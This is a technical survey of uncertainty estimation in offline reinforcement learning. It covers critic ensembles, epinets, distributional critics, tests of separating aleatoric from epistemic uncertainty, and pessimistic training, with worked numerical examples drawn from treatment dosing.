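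Independent targets avoid both effects and need no extra networks, because taking the minimum already requires computing every critic's estimate for the next action. But the critics still train on the same records and usually share the same policy.

### Distance from the data

A distance estimator measures how far a state and action lie from the recorded ones, for example by the distance to the tenth-nearest record. Searching millions of records at every step is slow, so Koprulu and colleagues train a network to approximate the distance. Their method, NUNO, uses one environment model instead of an ensemble. The model describes motion as predictable drift plus random diffusion, and the diffusion grows with the estimated distance, up to a fixed maximum.

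The simplest version of the network learns the average distance to all recorded points. Suppose half the recorded doses are 0 and the other half are 10. The average distance is 5 at both recorded doses, and also 5 at the unrecorded dose midway between them. Koprulu and colleagues recognise that this version fails when the data form several clusters, so they add training terms that push the output and its slope towards zero at recorded points and make the output curve upwards around them.

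The output of every distance network depends on the units of the variables. Suppose the dataset contains a patient with a blood pressure of 120 who received half a gram of a drug. A patient with the same blood pressure who receives double the dose is only 0.5 away from that record, while a patient with a blood pressure of 125 who receives half a gram is 5 away. If the dataset gives doses in milligrams, the double dose is 500 away. Rescaling every variable to the same spread is a common remedy, but it treats all variables as equally important.

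Distance to the nearest record also doesn't measure how precisely the data determine the average outcome. One record with exactly this dose and condition makes the distance zero. But if outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, the average estimated from that one record has a standard error of 4, and it would take 100 such records to reduce it to 0.4.

On the same twelve D4RL datasets, NUNO averages 83.8, or 82.4 when it also learns the reward function. MOBILE averages 80.0 and EDAC 76.0. NUNO's largest gains are on data from random policies. On the random Hopper dataset, it scores 73.2, against 31.9 for MOBILE and 25.3 for EDAC. MOBILE does better on the three datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour. The NUNO figures average the best score that each run reached during training, and an operator who cannot test policies in a simulator would not know when to stop training to get that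 score. NUNO also builds some physics into its model, so better predictions may account for part of the gain.

A more direct check of the signal used one of the Hopper datasets. The uncertainty estimate was highest for random actions and lowest for recorded ones, and the estimate for the policy's own actions fell towards the level for recorded actions during training. This shows that the signal ranks actions sensibly, but not how large the errors are at a given distance from the data.

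### Smaller substitutes for an ensemble

Using five hundred separate critics is practical for a simulated hopping robot because its networks are small. Larger networks require a method that uses less compute, such as having the critics share most of their weights.

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, store one weight matrix W per layer and two short vectors per critic. Multiplying the two vectors gives a grid of factors, and critic i uses W with each weight scaled by its factor:

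Wᵢ = W ∘ (vᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ denotes elementwise multiplication. For a 256 × 256 layer, ten separate critics need 655,360 weights. The shared version needs 65,536 + 10 × 512 = 70,656, about 8 percent more than a single critic.

Nguyen and colleagues compare their rank-one method with PBRL, an earlier ensemble algorithm. An epoch of training takes 17.8 seconds instead of 103, and memory use falls from 1.8 to 0.97 gigabytes. Part of the speedup comes from updating the policy less often and not sampling unrecorded actions to penalise. The method's average score over fifteen D4RL datasets is 83.6, against 74.4 for PBRL. NUNO's average of 83.8 covers only twelve of these datasets, since Koprulu and colleagues left out the three expert ones. On those twelve, the rank-one method averages 77.2, and most of the gap to NUNO comes from the three random datasets.

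The number of critics turned out to be a delicate setting. On data from a simulated walking robot, Nguyen and colleagues found:

| Critics | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

The formula for the minimum gives a k of 1.56 with 10 critics and only 1.88 with 20. Such a small change in a single penalty would not make estimates diverge, but it can compound because each target contains the previous penalty, and the next penalty grows if the disagreement grows along with the estimates. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of critics for each dataset by a random search between 2 and 20, which an operator without a simulator could not repeat.

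An epinet goes further and adds a small network to a single critic. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced the design, and Chenreddy and Delage adapted it to offline reinforcement learning. The prediction depends on an extra input z, a vector of random numbers:

Q(s, a, z) = μ(s, a) + L(s, a, z) + P(s, a, z)

The base critic μ provides the main value estimate. L is a small trainable network, and P is a small network with fixed random weights. Each draw of z produces a complete set of values, as if from another member of an ensemble, and the variation between draws is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

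Training must reduce this variation where records are plentiful. Chenreddy and Delage attach a fixed random unit vector c to each record and add b⟨c, z⟩ to its training target, where b is a chosen noise level and ⟨c, z⟩ is the dot product of c and z. Each z therefore corresponds to a slightly different version of the dataset. If n records describe the same state and action, their shifts partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the fitted value is about b/√n. With b = 1, that is 1 for a single record and 0.1 for a hundred. Where there are no records, L has not been trained to cancel the variation from P.

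Osband and colleagues judge such methods by joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several outcomes together and can distinguish chance from ignorance when a prediction of one outcome cannot. Compare a fair coin with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The next flip has a one-half probability of heads in both cases, but the probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and one half for the other.

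In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), most of the tuned methods were no better than one ordinary network at single predictions. The methods differed in joint predictions of ten outcomes, where an epinet with two layers of 15 units matched large ensembles using orders of magnitude less computation. The test problems came from randomly generated neural networks and involved no bootstrapping. Even many draws of z can be practical. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages the predictions from 1,000 draws for an image classifier, with added networks several orders of magnitude smaller than the classifier.

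Chenreddy and Delage tested their version with 1,000 recorded transitions from a simulated lunar lander. It scored 97, against 69 for SAC-N. An ordinary ensemble also scored 97 with the same elliptical set of plausible values, which reflects how the values of different actions vary together. The improvement therefore came from how the algorithm used the disagreement, while the epinet reduced the computation needed to achieve it.

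The weak point of an epinet is that L and P usually receive the base critic's internal features instead of the raw observation. If the critic represents an oddly shaped crate almost exactly like a familiar one, both networks receive familiar input for every z, and the signal stays low. The noise level b and the size of P also set the scale of the signal, so the designer has to calibrate it before choosing a threshold.

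### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Suppose each critic's error has a standard deviation of 1, and any two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.75. In a large ensemble, the critics' estimates then have a standard deviation of only 0.5 around their average, while the error of that average has a standard deviation of 0.87. With ten critics and independent errors, the lowest estimate exceeds the true value about once in a thousand cases, because all ten errors would have to be positive. With the correlated errors, this happens in about 20 percent of cases. It still happens in about 4 percent of cases with five hundred critics, and a policy optimized for high estimated values will tend to find those cases.

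Critics can share errors because they have the same architecture, features, training procedure and data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that common estimators are incomplete for a similar reason. An ordinary ensemble varies only the random parts of training, such as starting weights and data order, so it misses how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data.

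The omission is easiest to see in a model that predicts the average of five recorded outcomes. Such a model learns the same average from every random initialization, so the members of an ensemble all agree. Yet if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of that average is about 1.8.

Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem with one input to measure how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when it is trained on a single dataset. They drew 20 datasets, trained 10 networks on each, and compared the variation among all 200 networks with the disagreement in an ensemble trained on one dataset. The ensemble underestimated the variation. Training each network on its own resample of the dataset (statistical bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrapped targets) still gave too low an estimate, because resampling can only repeat records already in the dataset.

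The second omission is bias, the error that remains after averaging over datasets and random starts. In one region of the artificial problem, the true curve bends sharply and the outcomes contain almost no noise. The regularised networks all smoothed over the bends in the same way, so their epistemic estimate was low where their predictions were clearly wrong. Their aleatoric estimate was too high because it included the misfit as noise.

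Disagreement can also disappear during training. Chenreddy and Delage point out that if all draws of a value function fit the same target, the best fit is a single value with no variation. They recommend early stopping, a fixed prior network or a term that rewards variation. Jiménez and colleagues cite work on Bayesian neural networks in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as the networks grew larger. The estimate may therefore get worse with a larger model.

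Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, combining methods that capture different parts of that uncertainty, and checking separately for bias using held-out data or domain experts. In offline reinforcement learning, held-out data come from the same behaviour policy as the training data, so they cannot reveal a shared error about actions that policy never took.

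## Estimating aleatoric uncertainty and separating it from epistemic uncertainty

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how widely an action's individual returns vary around their average by learning the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. Agreement among several critics on the average return doesn't measure this spread. The learned spread is a reasonable estimate of aleatoric uncertainty where records are plentiful, but it can be badly wrong where they are missing, so an operator also needs to know how reliable it is.

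### Learning a distribution of returns

A common design gives the critic N outputs instead of one, each of them an estimate of a quantile. The quantile at level 0.1, for example, is the value that one return in ten falls below. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues space the levels evenly, at i/(N + 1), and train each output with the quantile regression loss. For an outcome z and an estimate q at level τ, the loss is

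τ(z − q) if z is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − z) if z is below q

At level 0.1, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much per unit of error as one that is too low. Training therefore lowers q until only one outcome in ten lies below it. At that point the updates cancel on average, because nine outcomes in ten raise q with a weight of 0.1 and one in ten lowers it with a weight of 0.9.

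The algorithm calculates possible returns from the reward and the critic's own estimates for the next state and action, as in the ordinary Bellman target. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the estimated quantiles are 0, 10 and 20, the algorithm treats 1, 10 and 19 as three possible returns.

The term "value distribution" has two meanings in this literature. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) points out that researchers first used it for the distribution of returns. But a value is an average over chance, so it is a single number under a known model of the world, and a distribution over values expresses epistemic uncertainty. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term in this second sense. To sample a value, it draws one plausible environment, computes the distribution of returns there, and averages it.

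### Reading the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With 50 quantiles, averaging the lowest five approximates CVaR at 10 percent. The two actions below have the same mean and variance but different tails.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible returns | 7 or 13, equally likely | 11 in nine cases of ten, 1 in the tenth |
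| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 9 | 9 |
| CVaR at 10 percent | 7 | 1 |
| CVaR at 50 percent | 7 | 9 |

Judged by CVaR, A is clearly safer at the 10 percent level, the actions tie at 25 percent, and B is safer at 50 percent because the worst half of its outcomes includes many returns of 11. The operator therefore has to choose the level based on the harm to be avoided, since a level chosen for convenience may favour the action with worse extreme outcomes.

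A critic with too few quantiles cannot represent rare disasters. With 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at about the 2 percent level. The earlier treatment has a return of 10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −90 in the remaining one, so all 50 quantiles are correctly 10 and the estimated spread is zero. Representing the bad outcome would take at least 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles, and training the lowest one would take many thousands of records.

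### Narrow distributions where data are missing

An estimated distribution has statistical error, which *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats as a separate, epistemic uncertainty. The error is worst in the tail. With 20 records of action B, there is a 12 percent probability that none has a return of 1, and a critic fitted to those records would predict a return of 11 with certainty.

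Where the dataset has no records of an action, the critic's quantile outputs are extrapolations. Suppose a dataset contains only doses of 1 and 2. The 10 percent quantile of the return is 4 at dose 1 and 7 at dose 2, and the 90 percent quantile is 16 at dose 1 and 13 at dose 2. A network that continues both trends in a straight line predicts 10 for both quantiles at dose 3. The critic therefore predicts a guaranteed return of 10 for a dose that is not in the dataset. At dose 4 the quantiles cross, with the 10 percent quantile at 13 and the 90 percent quantile at 7.

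If the recorded quantiles had been moving apart, the learned distribution would have become too wide instead. Clements and colleagues note that, away from the data, the variance of the learned quantiles mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A narrow distribution is therefore not evidence of safety unless something else shows that the records support it.

Some offline algorithms correct for this during training. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lowers the estimated quantiles, especially for out-of-distribution actions, so that they stay below the true ones. This protects against overestimates but makes the output harder to interpret, because a low CVaR from such a critic may mean either that the action is risky or that the dataset hardly contains it.

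Better models of the return distribution have not solved the problem. *Value Flows* (2025) learns the full distribution of returns with a flow, a network that gradually turns random noise into samples of the return, and outperforms earlier offline methods on complex control tasks. However, the paper lists as a limitation that it is still unclear how to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with the method.

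### Exact separation in small problems

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated most cleanly when there are few enough states to list and the modeller can write down a probability distribution over everything unknown. Valdettaro and Faisal assume the rewards are known, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain. For each state and action, they start from a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that works like a small number of imaginary records for each possible next state. Adding the real counts to the imaginary ones gives the exact posterior.

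As described earlier, the method solves linear equations for each table drawn from the posterior. If T holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and r the rewards, the average returns from all states are

v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The variances obey a Bellman equation of their own:

Var(s) = w(s) + γ² E[Var(s′)]

Here w(s) is the variance of r(s) + γv(s′) over the possible next states s′. This equation resembles the uncertainty Bellman equation for epistemic variance, but it doesn't assume independent errors. It is exact because, within one table, what happens after the next state depends only on that state.

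Solving the equations takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of states. The alternative is to simulate many trajectories in each sampled table. Valdettaro and Faisal conclude that for fewer than 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.999, solving the equations exactly takes less computation than simulation for the same accuracy. With that discount factor, each simulated trajectory has to be very long, because a reward 4,600 steps ahead still has about 1 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

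A one-step example shows how the aleatoric and epistemic terms behave. A treatment has a return of 10 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and the true recovery rate is 80 percent. The prior treats every recovery rate as equally likely, and 80 percent of the recorded patients recover.

| Records | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 16.2 |
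| 1,000 | 0.016 | 16.0 |

The epistemic term falls roughly in proportion to the number of records, and the aleatoric term settles at its true value of 16. But in the top row, where there are no records, the method attributes two thirds of the variance to chance. That figure comes entirely from the prior, so it would be the same for a treatment that always works. An operator who looked at the proportion of the two terms would wrongly conclude that more data could not help much, when the first ten records would remove most of the epistemic variance.

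The split also depends on how aleatoric uncertainty is defined. Clements and colleagues average each quantile over the plausible models and call the variance of those averaged quantiles aleatoric. For the same prior with no records, their formula gives 8.3 for the aleatoric part and 16.7 for the epistemic part, the reverse of the earlier split. Both formulas give a total of 25, and they give the same parts once records are plentiful.

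The prior matters even more when an action could lead to many states. Suppose there are 1,000 states, the prior counts as one imaginary record for each, and all ten real records of an action lead to the same next state. The posterior gives that state a probability of only 1.1 percent and leaves the other 98.9 percent to transitions that nobody has observed. With a thousandth of an imaginary record per state, that probability rises to 91 percent. Valdettaro and Faisal therefore use a sparse version of the prior for the AI Clinician problem, in which earlier researchers had grouped the conditions and treatments of intensive care patients with sepsis into a finite list. That grouping is also an assumption, and if one state combines patients who respond differently, the method will count the difference between them as chance.

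### Approximations with neural networks

When the data are images or continuous measurements, the states can't be listed and exact posteriors are intractable. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bayesian approach by learning an approximate posterior over the dynamics, then uses it to estimate a policy's value and to tune the algorithm without online trials. Most methods instead treat a few networks as if they were samples from a posterior.

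Clements and colleagues estimate both uncertainties with only two quantile networks. The epistemic estimate is half the squared difference between the networks' outputs, averaged over the quantiles, and the aleatoric estimate is the covariance of the two sets of quantiles. For example, if one network predicts 4, 10 and 16 for three quantiles of an action's return and the other predicts 8, 10 and 12, the epistemic variance is 5.3 and the aleatoric variance is 8. Estimating the aleatoric variance from one network alone would give 24 or 2.7, depending on the network. The covariance works better because errors that are independent between the networks cancel on average, while the spread common to both remains.

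Errors that the networks share do not cancel. If two networks both extrapolate to a guaranteed return of 10 at dose 3, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are both zero. The networks also train on shared targets, so the epistemic estimate covers only one step ahead, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested the aleatoric estimate in a small grid world with a cliff. The route along the edge returns 4.8 on average but carries a 5 percent chance of falling on the windy squares, while a safe route always returns 4. An agent that penalised the covariance estimate learned the safe route sooner, and fell less often during training, than one that penalised a single network's spread. That spread was too large early in training. Both agents could try the cliff and learn from their falls, but an offline learner with the same bias could not correct its estimate this way.

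In another approach, each network predicts a mean and a variance directly, and the variance decomposition is applied across the networks. This is simple to add to an ensemble, but it misses the same uncertainty the ensemble misses. Valdettaro and Faisal also report that an earlier ensemble of distributional networks for treatment decisions did not behave consistently as the data grew.

### A test in reinforcement learning

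In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues set out four requirements:

- Epistemic uncertainty about an environment should fall as the agent trains longer in it.
- An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn from fewer steps than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
- Epistemic uncertainty should be greater in environments very unlike the training environment.
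- Sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also give better results in changed environments after training.

They added four uncertainty methods to DQN, a standard algorithm for problems with a short list of actions: dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and a posterior network. Dropout switches off random parts of one network at each prediction and measures how the output varies. Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, on top of a network's features. A posterior network estimates how densely the training data cover a region of its features and treats that density as an amount of evidence.

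The agents learned three simulated tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft), with five random seeds per task. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers replaced every observation with random noise and checked whether epistemic uncertainty distinguished the noise from normal operation.

Only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, while that of the other three methods rose or failed to settle. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network detected the noise very well, but dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Every method that estimated both kinds of uncertainty did better on the sampling requirements with its epistemic estimate. Changes to the actions, as opposed to the observations, were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods has a theoretical guarantee for them.

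This counts against ensembles, but the evidence is indirect for offline use because the agents trained online and the exploration requirement does not apply to a fixed dataset. More importantly, a method can detect well without separating the two uncertainties. Deep kernel learning was among the best detectors, yet Charpentier and colleagues note that it does not separate them at all. A direct test has to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, or compare the estimates with known true amounts of each. The studies that do this come from supervised learning, where a model predicts recorded labels and no policy optimization exploits its errors.

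### Changing one kind at a time

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026; first version 2024) ran two experiments on classifiers. In one, they trained on between 1 and 100 percent of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other, they randomly swapped between 0 and 100 percent of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric estimate. They used the drop in accuracy to measure how much uncertainty each change added.

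In a good pair of estimates, each estimate's correlation with that measure is 1 for its own kind of uncertainty and 0 for the other kind. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is the average distance of the four correlations from these ideal values, so a perfect method scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty under both names would have a correlation of 1 in all four cases. Two of those would be right and two would be off by 1, for a score of 0.5.

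Averaged over two image datasets, one table of wine measurements and one set of brain recordings, the errors were:

| Method | Split by predicted variance | Split by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect (switches off single weights) | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout (draws weights from a learned distribution) | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.590 | 0.434 |

No variance-based combination beats 0.5, the score for not separating the two kinds of uncertainty at all. The entropy-based split does better, but not by much. It treats the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the extra entropy of their combined prediction as epistemic uncertainty. Flipout has the lowest average score, although de Jong and colleagues recommend ensembles overall.

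Most of the remaining error is leakage between the estimates. On a standard set of small photographs, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, even though the images and labels were no noisier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the epistemic estimate from an ensemble had a leakage of only 0.015, but the aleatoric estimate had a leakage of 0.947. An operator with such a system could put some trust in the epistemic estimate but very little in the aleatoric one.

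Starting from a pretrained network made the separation much worse. Three networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch on the same task. The fine-tuned networks' epistemic estimates were also much smaller overall. This matters for any deployment that builds its critics on one pretrained model, although the numbers may not carry over from classification to value estimates.

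De Jong and colleagues measure error across whole datasets, so a low error does not guarantee that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are separated correctly for a single image. They advise against trusting such estimates in high-stakes use without evaluating them thoroughly in the specific setting.

### Tests where the true uncertainty is known

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built regression problems in which they could calculate the right answer for each input. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise. Combining the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two levels of data coverage gave 312 tasks. They ran 17 methods on these tasks, with ten seeds each.

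Their definition of epistemic uncertainty includes a part that ensembles miss. Under squared error, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the functions that remain plausible given the data, plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. If the plausible values average 10 with a variance of 4, and the model predicts 13, its epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 3² = 13. An ensemble whose networks all predict 13 would give an estimate of zero epistemic uncertainty.

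The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes ranked highest on both. Every method tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full epistemic uncertainty, so it captured its own model's bias less well. The ranking of the methods changed little across datasets, noise types and families of functions.

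Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and tested which could recognise red wines by their epistemic uncertainty. Red wines lie far from white wines in the data, and the ranking on this task closely matched the ranking against the true uncertainty. When they compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, agreement between the rankings fell to roughly chance, and ensembles moved to the top. The pure noise used to test methods in reinforcement learning is also far from normal observations, so detecting it is weak evidence that a method can detect subtler departures. Deep kernel learning, which did well on that noise test, reached a correlation of only 0.38 with the true epistemic uncertainty here. A related design that constrains the network to preserve distances between inputs reached 0.65.

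A high correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates is a reason to investigate the method, but it should be compared with the true correlation rather than with zero. A popular argument that separation has already failed relies on such correlations. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, cite image-classification results in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. De Jong and colleagues answer that the true quantities may be correlated too, for example if rare cases are also noisy. In the regression problems of Wizgall and colleagues, the true correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the plausible functions averaged 0.42. Most methods came within about 0.15 of that, but one reached 1.00, so its two estimates always ranked the inputs identically.

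None of these tests involves bootstrapped targets, long sequences of decisions or a policy that tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. These make separation harder in offline reinforcement learning, so the supervised results probably overstate how well a critic would separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Whether two categories are enough

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, argues that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for, which is a problem even before anything is measured. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, and the average spread that plausible versions of a model predict. These quantities can all differ, and "epistemic" has a similar range of meanings.

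Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a case like the earlier coin, which has either two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum, because the two models predict opposite results. If it means the number of models that are still plausible, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. If it means distance from the data, the answer depends on how many similar cases the data contain. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. When someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some definitions count the resulting error as irreducible, and others count it as epistemic because a better model would remove it.

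Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty, for a given decision, as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under current beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which more observations are expected to lower that loss. Uncertainty is the variance when the loss is squared error, and other losses give other measures.

The earlier example with four equally plausible models illustrates this. The familiar action has average returns of 10, 10, 11 and 9 under the four models, and the untried one has 2, 8, 14 and 20. An operator who must choose now would pick the untried action, which has the higher expected return, 11. If the operator could first find out which model is right, the best choices would return 10, 10, 14 and 20, an average of 13.5, so the information is worth 2.5. If every prediction for the untried action were 10 higher, its epistemic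 variance would still be 45, but the information would be worth nothing for this decision because the untried action would be the better choice under every model.

Other researchers keep the two categories and try to define them more precisely. De Jong and colleagues define what successful separation would require, and Wizgall and colleagues define a target to measure against. *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Nong, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) changes the mathematics instead. It keeps probability for chance but represents ignorance with possibility theory, which grades how compatible each hypothesis is with the evidence. Several hypotheses can be fully possible at once, so complete ignorance need not be represented by a uniform probability distribution. In the treatment example, a uniform distribution over recovery rates produced an aleatoric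 variance of 16.7 from no data.

The critics are right that a figure labelled "epistemic" means little without the formula, the prior and the kind of data that would reduce it. The target that Wizgall and colleagues define is itself an expected loss, so the better attempts to defend the distinction have moved towards the critics' position. For someone running a system, the distinction is useful mainly for deciding which remedy would work, and a wrong choice has serious consequences.

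### What goes wrong when the labels are swapped

Suppose a hospital's system classifies aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. It has thousands of records for a treatment whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, yet it flags the treatment as needing more data. Ten thousand more records of the same kind would make the estimate of the average outcome more precise, but the next patient's outcome would be just as hard to predict. The system would also send every such patient to a physician for review, leaving physicians less time for the cases that the data do not cover.

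The review is sometimes useful because, as De Jong and colleagues point out, the people using a decision support system often have information the model lacks. If the physician can see something that separates the good outcomes from the bad ones, the remedy is to start recording it, as with the enzyme in the earlier example.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the system labels epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, the operator may respond by making the policy risk-averse, for example by choosing the action with the highest CVaR at 10 percent. At the unrecorded dose of 3, the extrapolated distribution puts all its probability on 10, so its CVaR is 10. The recorded dose of 2, with real outcomes spread around the same median, has a CVaR of at most 7. The risk-averse policy therefore picks the dose that nobody has tried. Using a lower CVaR level strengthens this preference, because it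 reduces the CVaR of the recorded dose while that of the unrecorded dose stays at 10.

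## Training a policy that takes account of uncertainty

The risk-averse policy picks the unrecorded dose of 3 because its training penalises risk from chance but ignores risk from missing data. A designer can account for missing data during training in three ways. Pessimism lowers the estimated value of actions that are poorly supported by the data, or optimises the policy for the worst model that fits the data. Joint risk aversion trains the policy to avoid actions that may turn out badly, whether from chance or missing data. Bayesian adaptation trains a policy with memory across many plausible environments, so that it can infer during use which one it is in.

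These approaches can lead to different choices even in the small example with four models. Planning for the worst model leads to the familiar action, whose lowest predicted average is 9, compared with 2 for the untried one. Averaging over the models leads to the untried action, with an average of 11 compared with 10. If the choice comes up many times, a policy with a memory can try the untried action once and go back to the familiar one if the result is close to 2.

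### Penalties and worst-case models

Many pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the reward at each simulated step. In the form that Ni and colleagues give, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r − λU(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where U is an uncertainty signal and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Small penalties add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step lowers the value by 10 in a task that never ends.

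MOPO works this way, but MOReL, another method from 2020, uses a threshold. If its models' predictions differ too much for a state and action, the simulated episode ends with a large penalty. Ni and colleagues point out that this prevents bootstrapping in uncertain regions, which lets MOReL simulate up to 500 steps, while MOPO usually stops after one to five.

With a critic ensemble, the designer can penalise the value directly, by subtracting a multiple of the critics' disagreement or using their lowest estimate. Subtracting an amount from a training target has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward. Where the penalty is subtracted matters less than whether U measures disagreement about the next state or about the return, since the two can differ greatly, as with the robot at the edge of the loading dock.

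Planning for the worst plausible model replaces the penalty with a search:

max over policies π of (min over plausible models m of J(π, m))

Here J(π, m) is the average return of policy π in model m. RAMBO (2022) trains the policy and the model against each other, adjusting the model to lower the policy's estimated value while keeping the model close to the data.

Some methods without an explicit model also treat unrecorded actions pessimistically. Several algorithms, including the one that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, allow only recorded actions in the Bellman target. Ni and colleagues prove that this gives the same values as planning for a world where every unrecorded action leads to the lowest possible reward forever. If that reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every unrecorded action has a value of −100. In this exact form, the method ignores how similar an unrecorded action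 is to a recorded one, so an unrecorded dose one milligram away from a recorded dose gets the same value as an unrecorded lethal dose.

A softer version lets the model depart from the estimated one at a cost. With a standard measure of the distance between distributions as the cost, the planning value of the next state is approximately

average value − variance of the value / (2α)

where a larger α makes departures more expensive. Suppose the next state is worth 14 or 6 with equal probability, so the average is 10 and the variance 16. With α = 8, the planning value is about 9. This variance comes from chance, so the reduction of 1 remains however many records there are. Ni and colleagues note that the variance across an ensemble of models blends chance with missing data, and that researchers have interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both. A low penalised value is therefore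 not proof that data are missing.

### What pessimism can guarantee

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that a penalty that meets one condition limits the loss from missing data. Their algorithm is for tasks with a fixed number of steps and works backwards from the last step. For every state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and keeps the result within the range of possible returns. In each state, it then picks the action with the highest penalised value and uses that value in the estimates for the step before.

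The condition is that Γ must be at least as large as the error in the estimate. This has to hold for every state, action and step at once, with high probability over the data that the operator might have collected. The policy's loss of average return, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

2 × Σₕ E*[Γ(sₕ, aₕ)]

Here h indexes the steps, and E* is an average over the states the best policy would visit and the actions it would take in the real environment.

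The idea of the proof is visible in a task with one step. Let μ(a) be the true average return of action a and μ̂(a) its estimate. If a* is the best action and â the one that the algorithm chooses, then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because the estimate for â is too high by at most Γ(â). The second holds because the algorithm chose â over a*. The third holds because the estimate for a* is too low by at most Γ(a*). The penalty for the chosen action does not appear in the final expression, so the bound on the loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action.

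For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues define an error ι for each state and action as the true average of the reward plus the algorithm's estimated value of the next state, minus its estimated value of the action. The loss is at most the sum of ι along the best policy's path minus the sum along the learned policy's path. Without a penalty, the learned policy favors actions with overestimated values, where ι is negative, and subtracting these negative errors makes the loss large. A valid penalty keeps ι between 0 and 2Γ. The learned policy's path then adds nothing to the loss, and the best policy's path adds at most 2Γ per step.

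In a problem with few states, a suitable penalty for an action with n records is about c/√n. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 and the designer sets c to 8, the penalty is two standard errors.

| | Familiar treatment | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 10,000 | 4 |
| Estimated average return | 10 | 12 |
| Penalty, 8/√n | 0.08 | 4 |
| Penalised estimate | 9.92 | 8 |
| Limit on the loss if this treatment is best | 0.16 | 8 |

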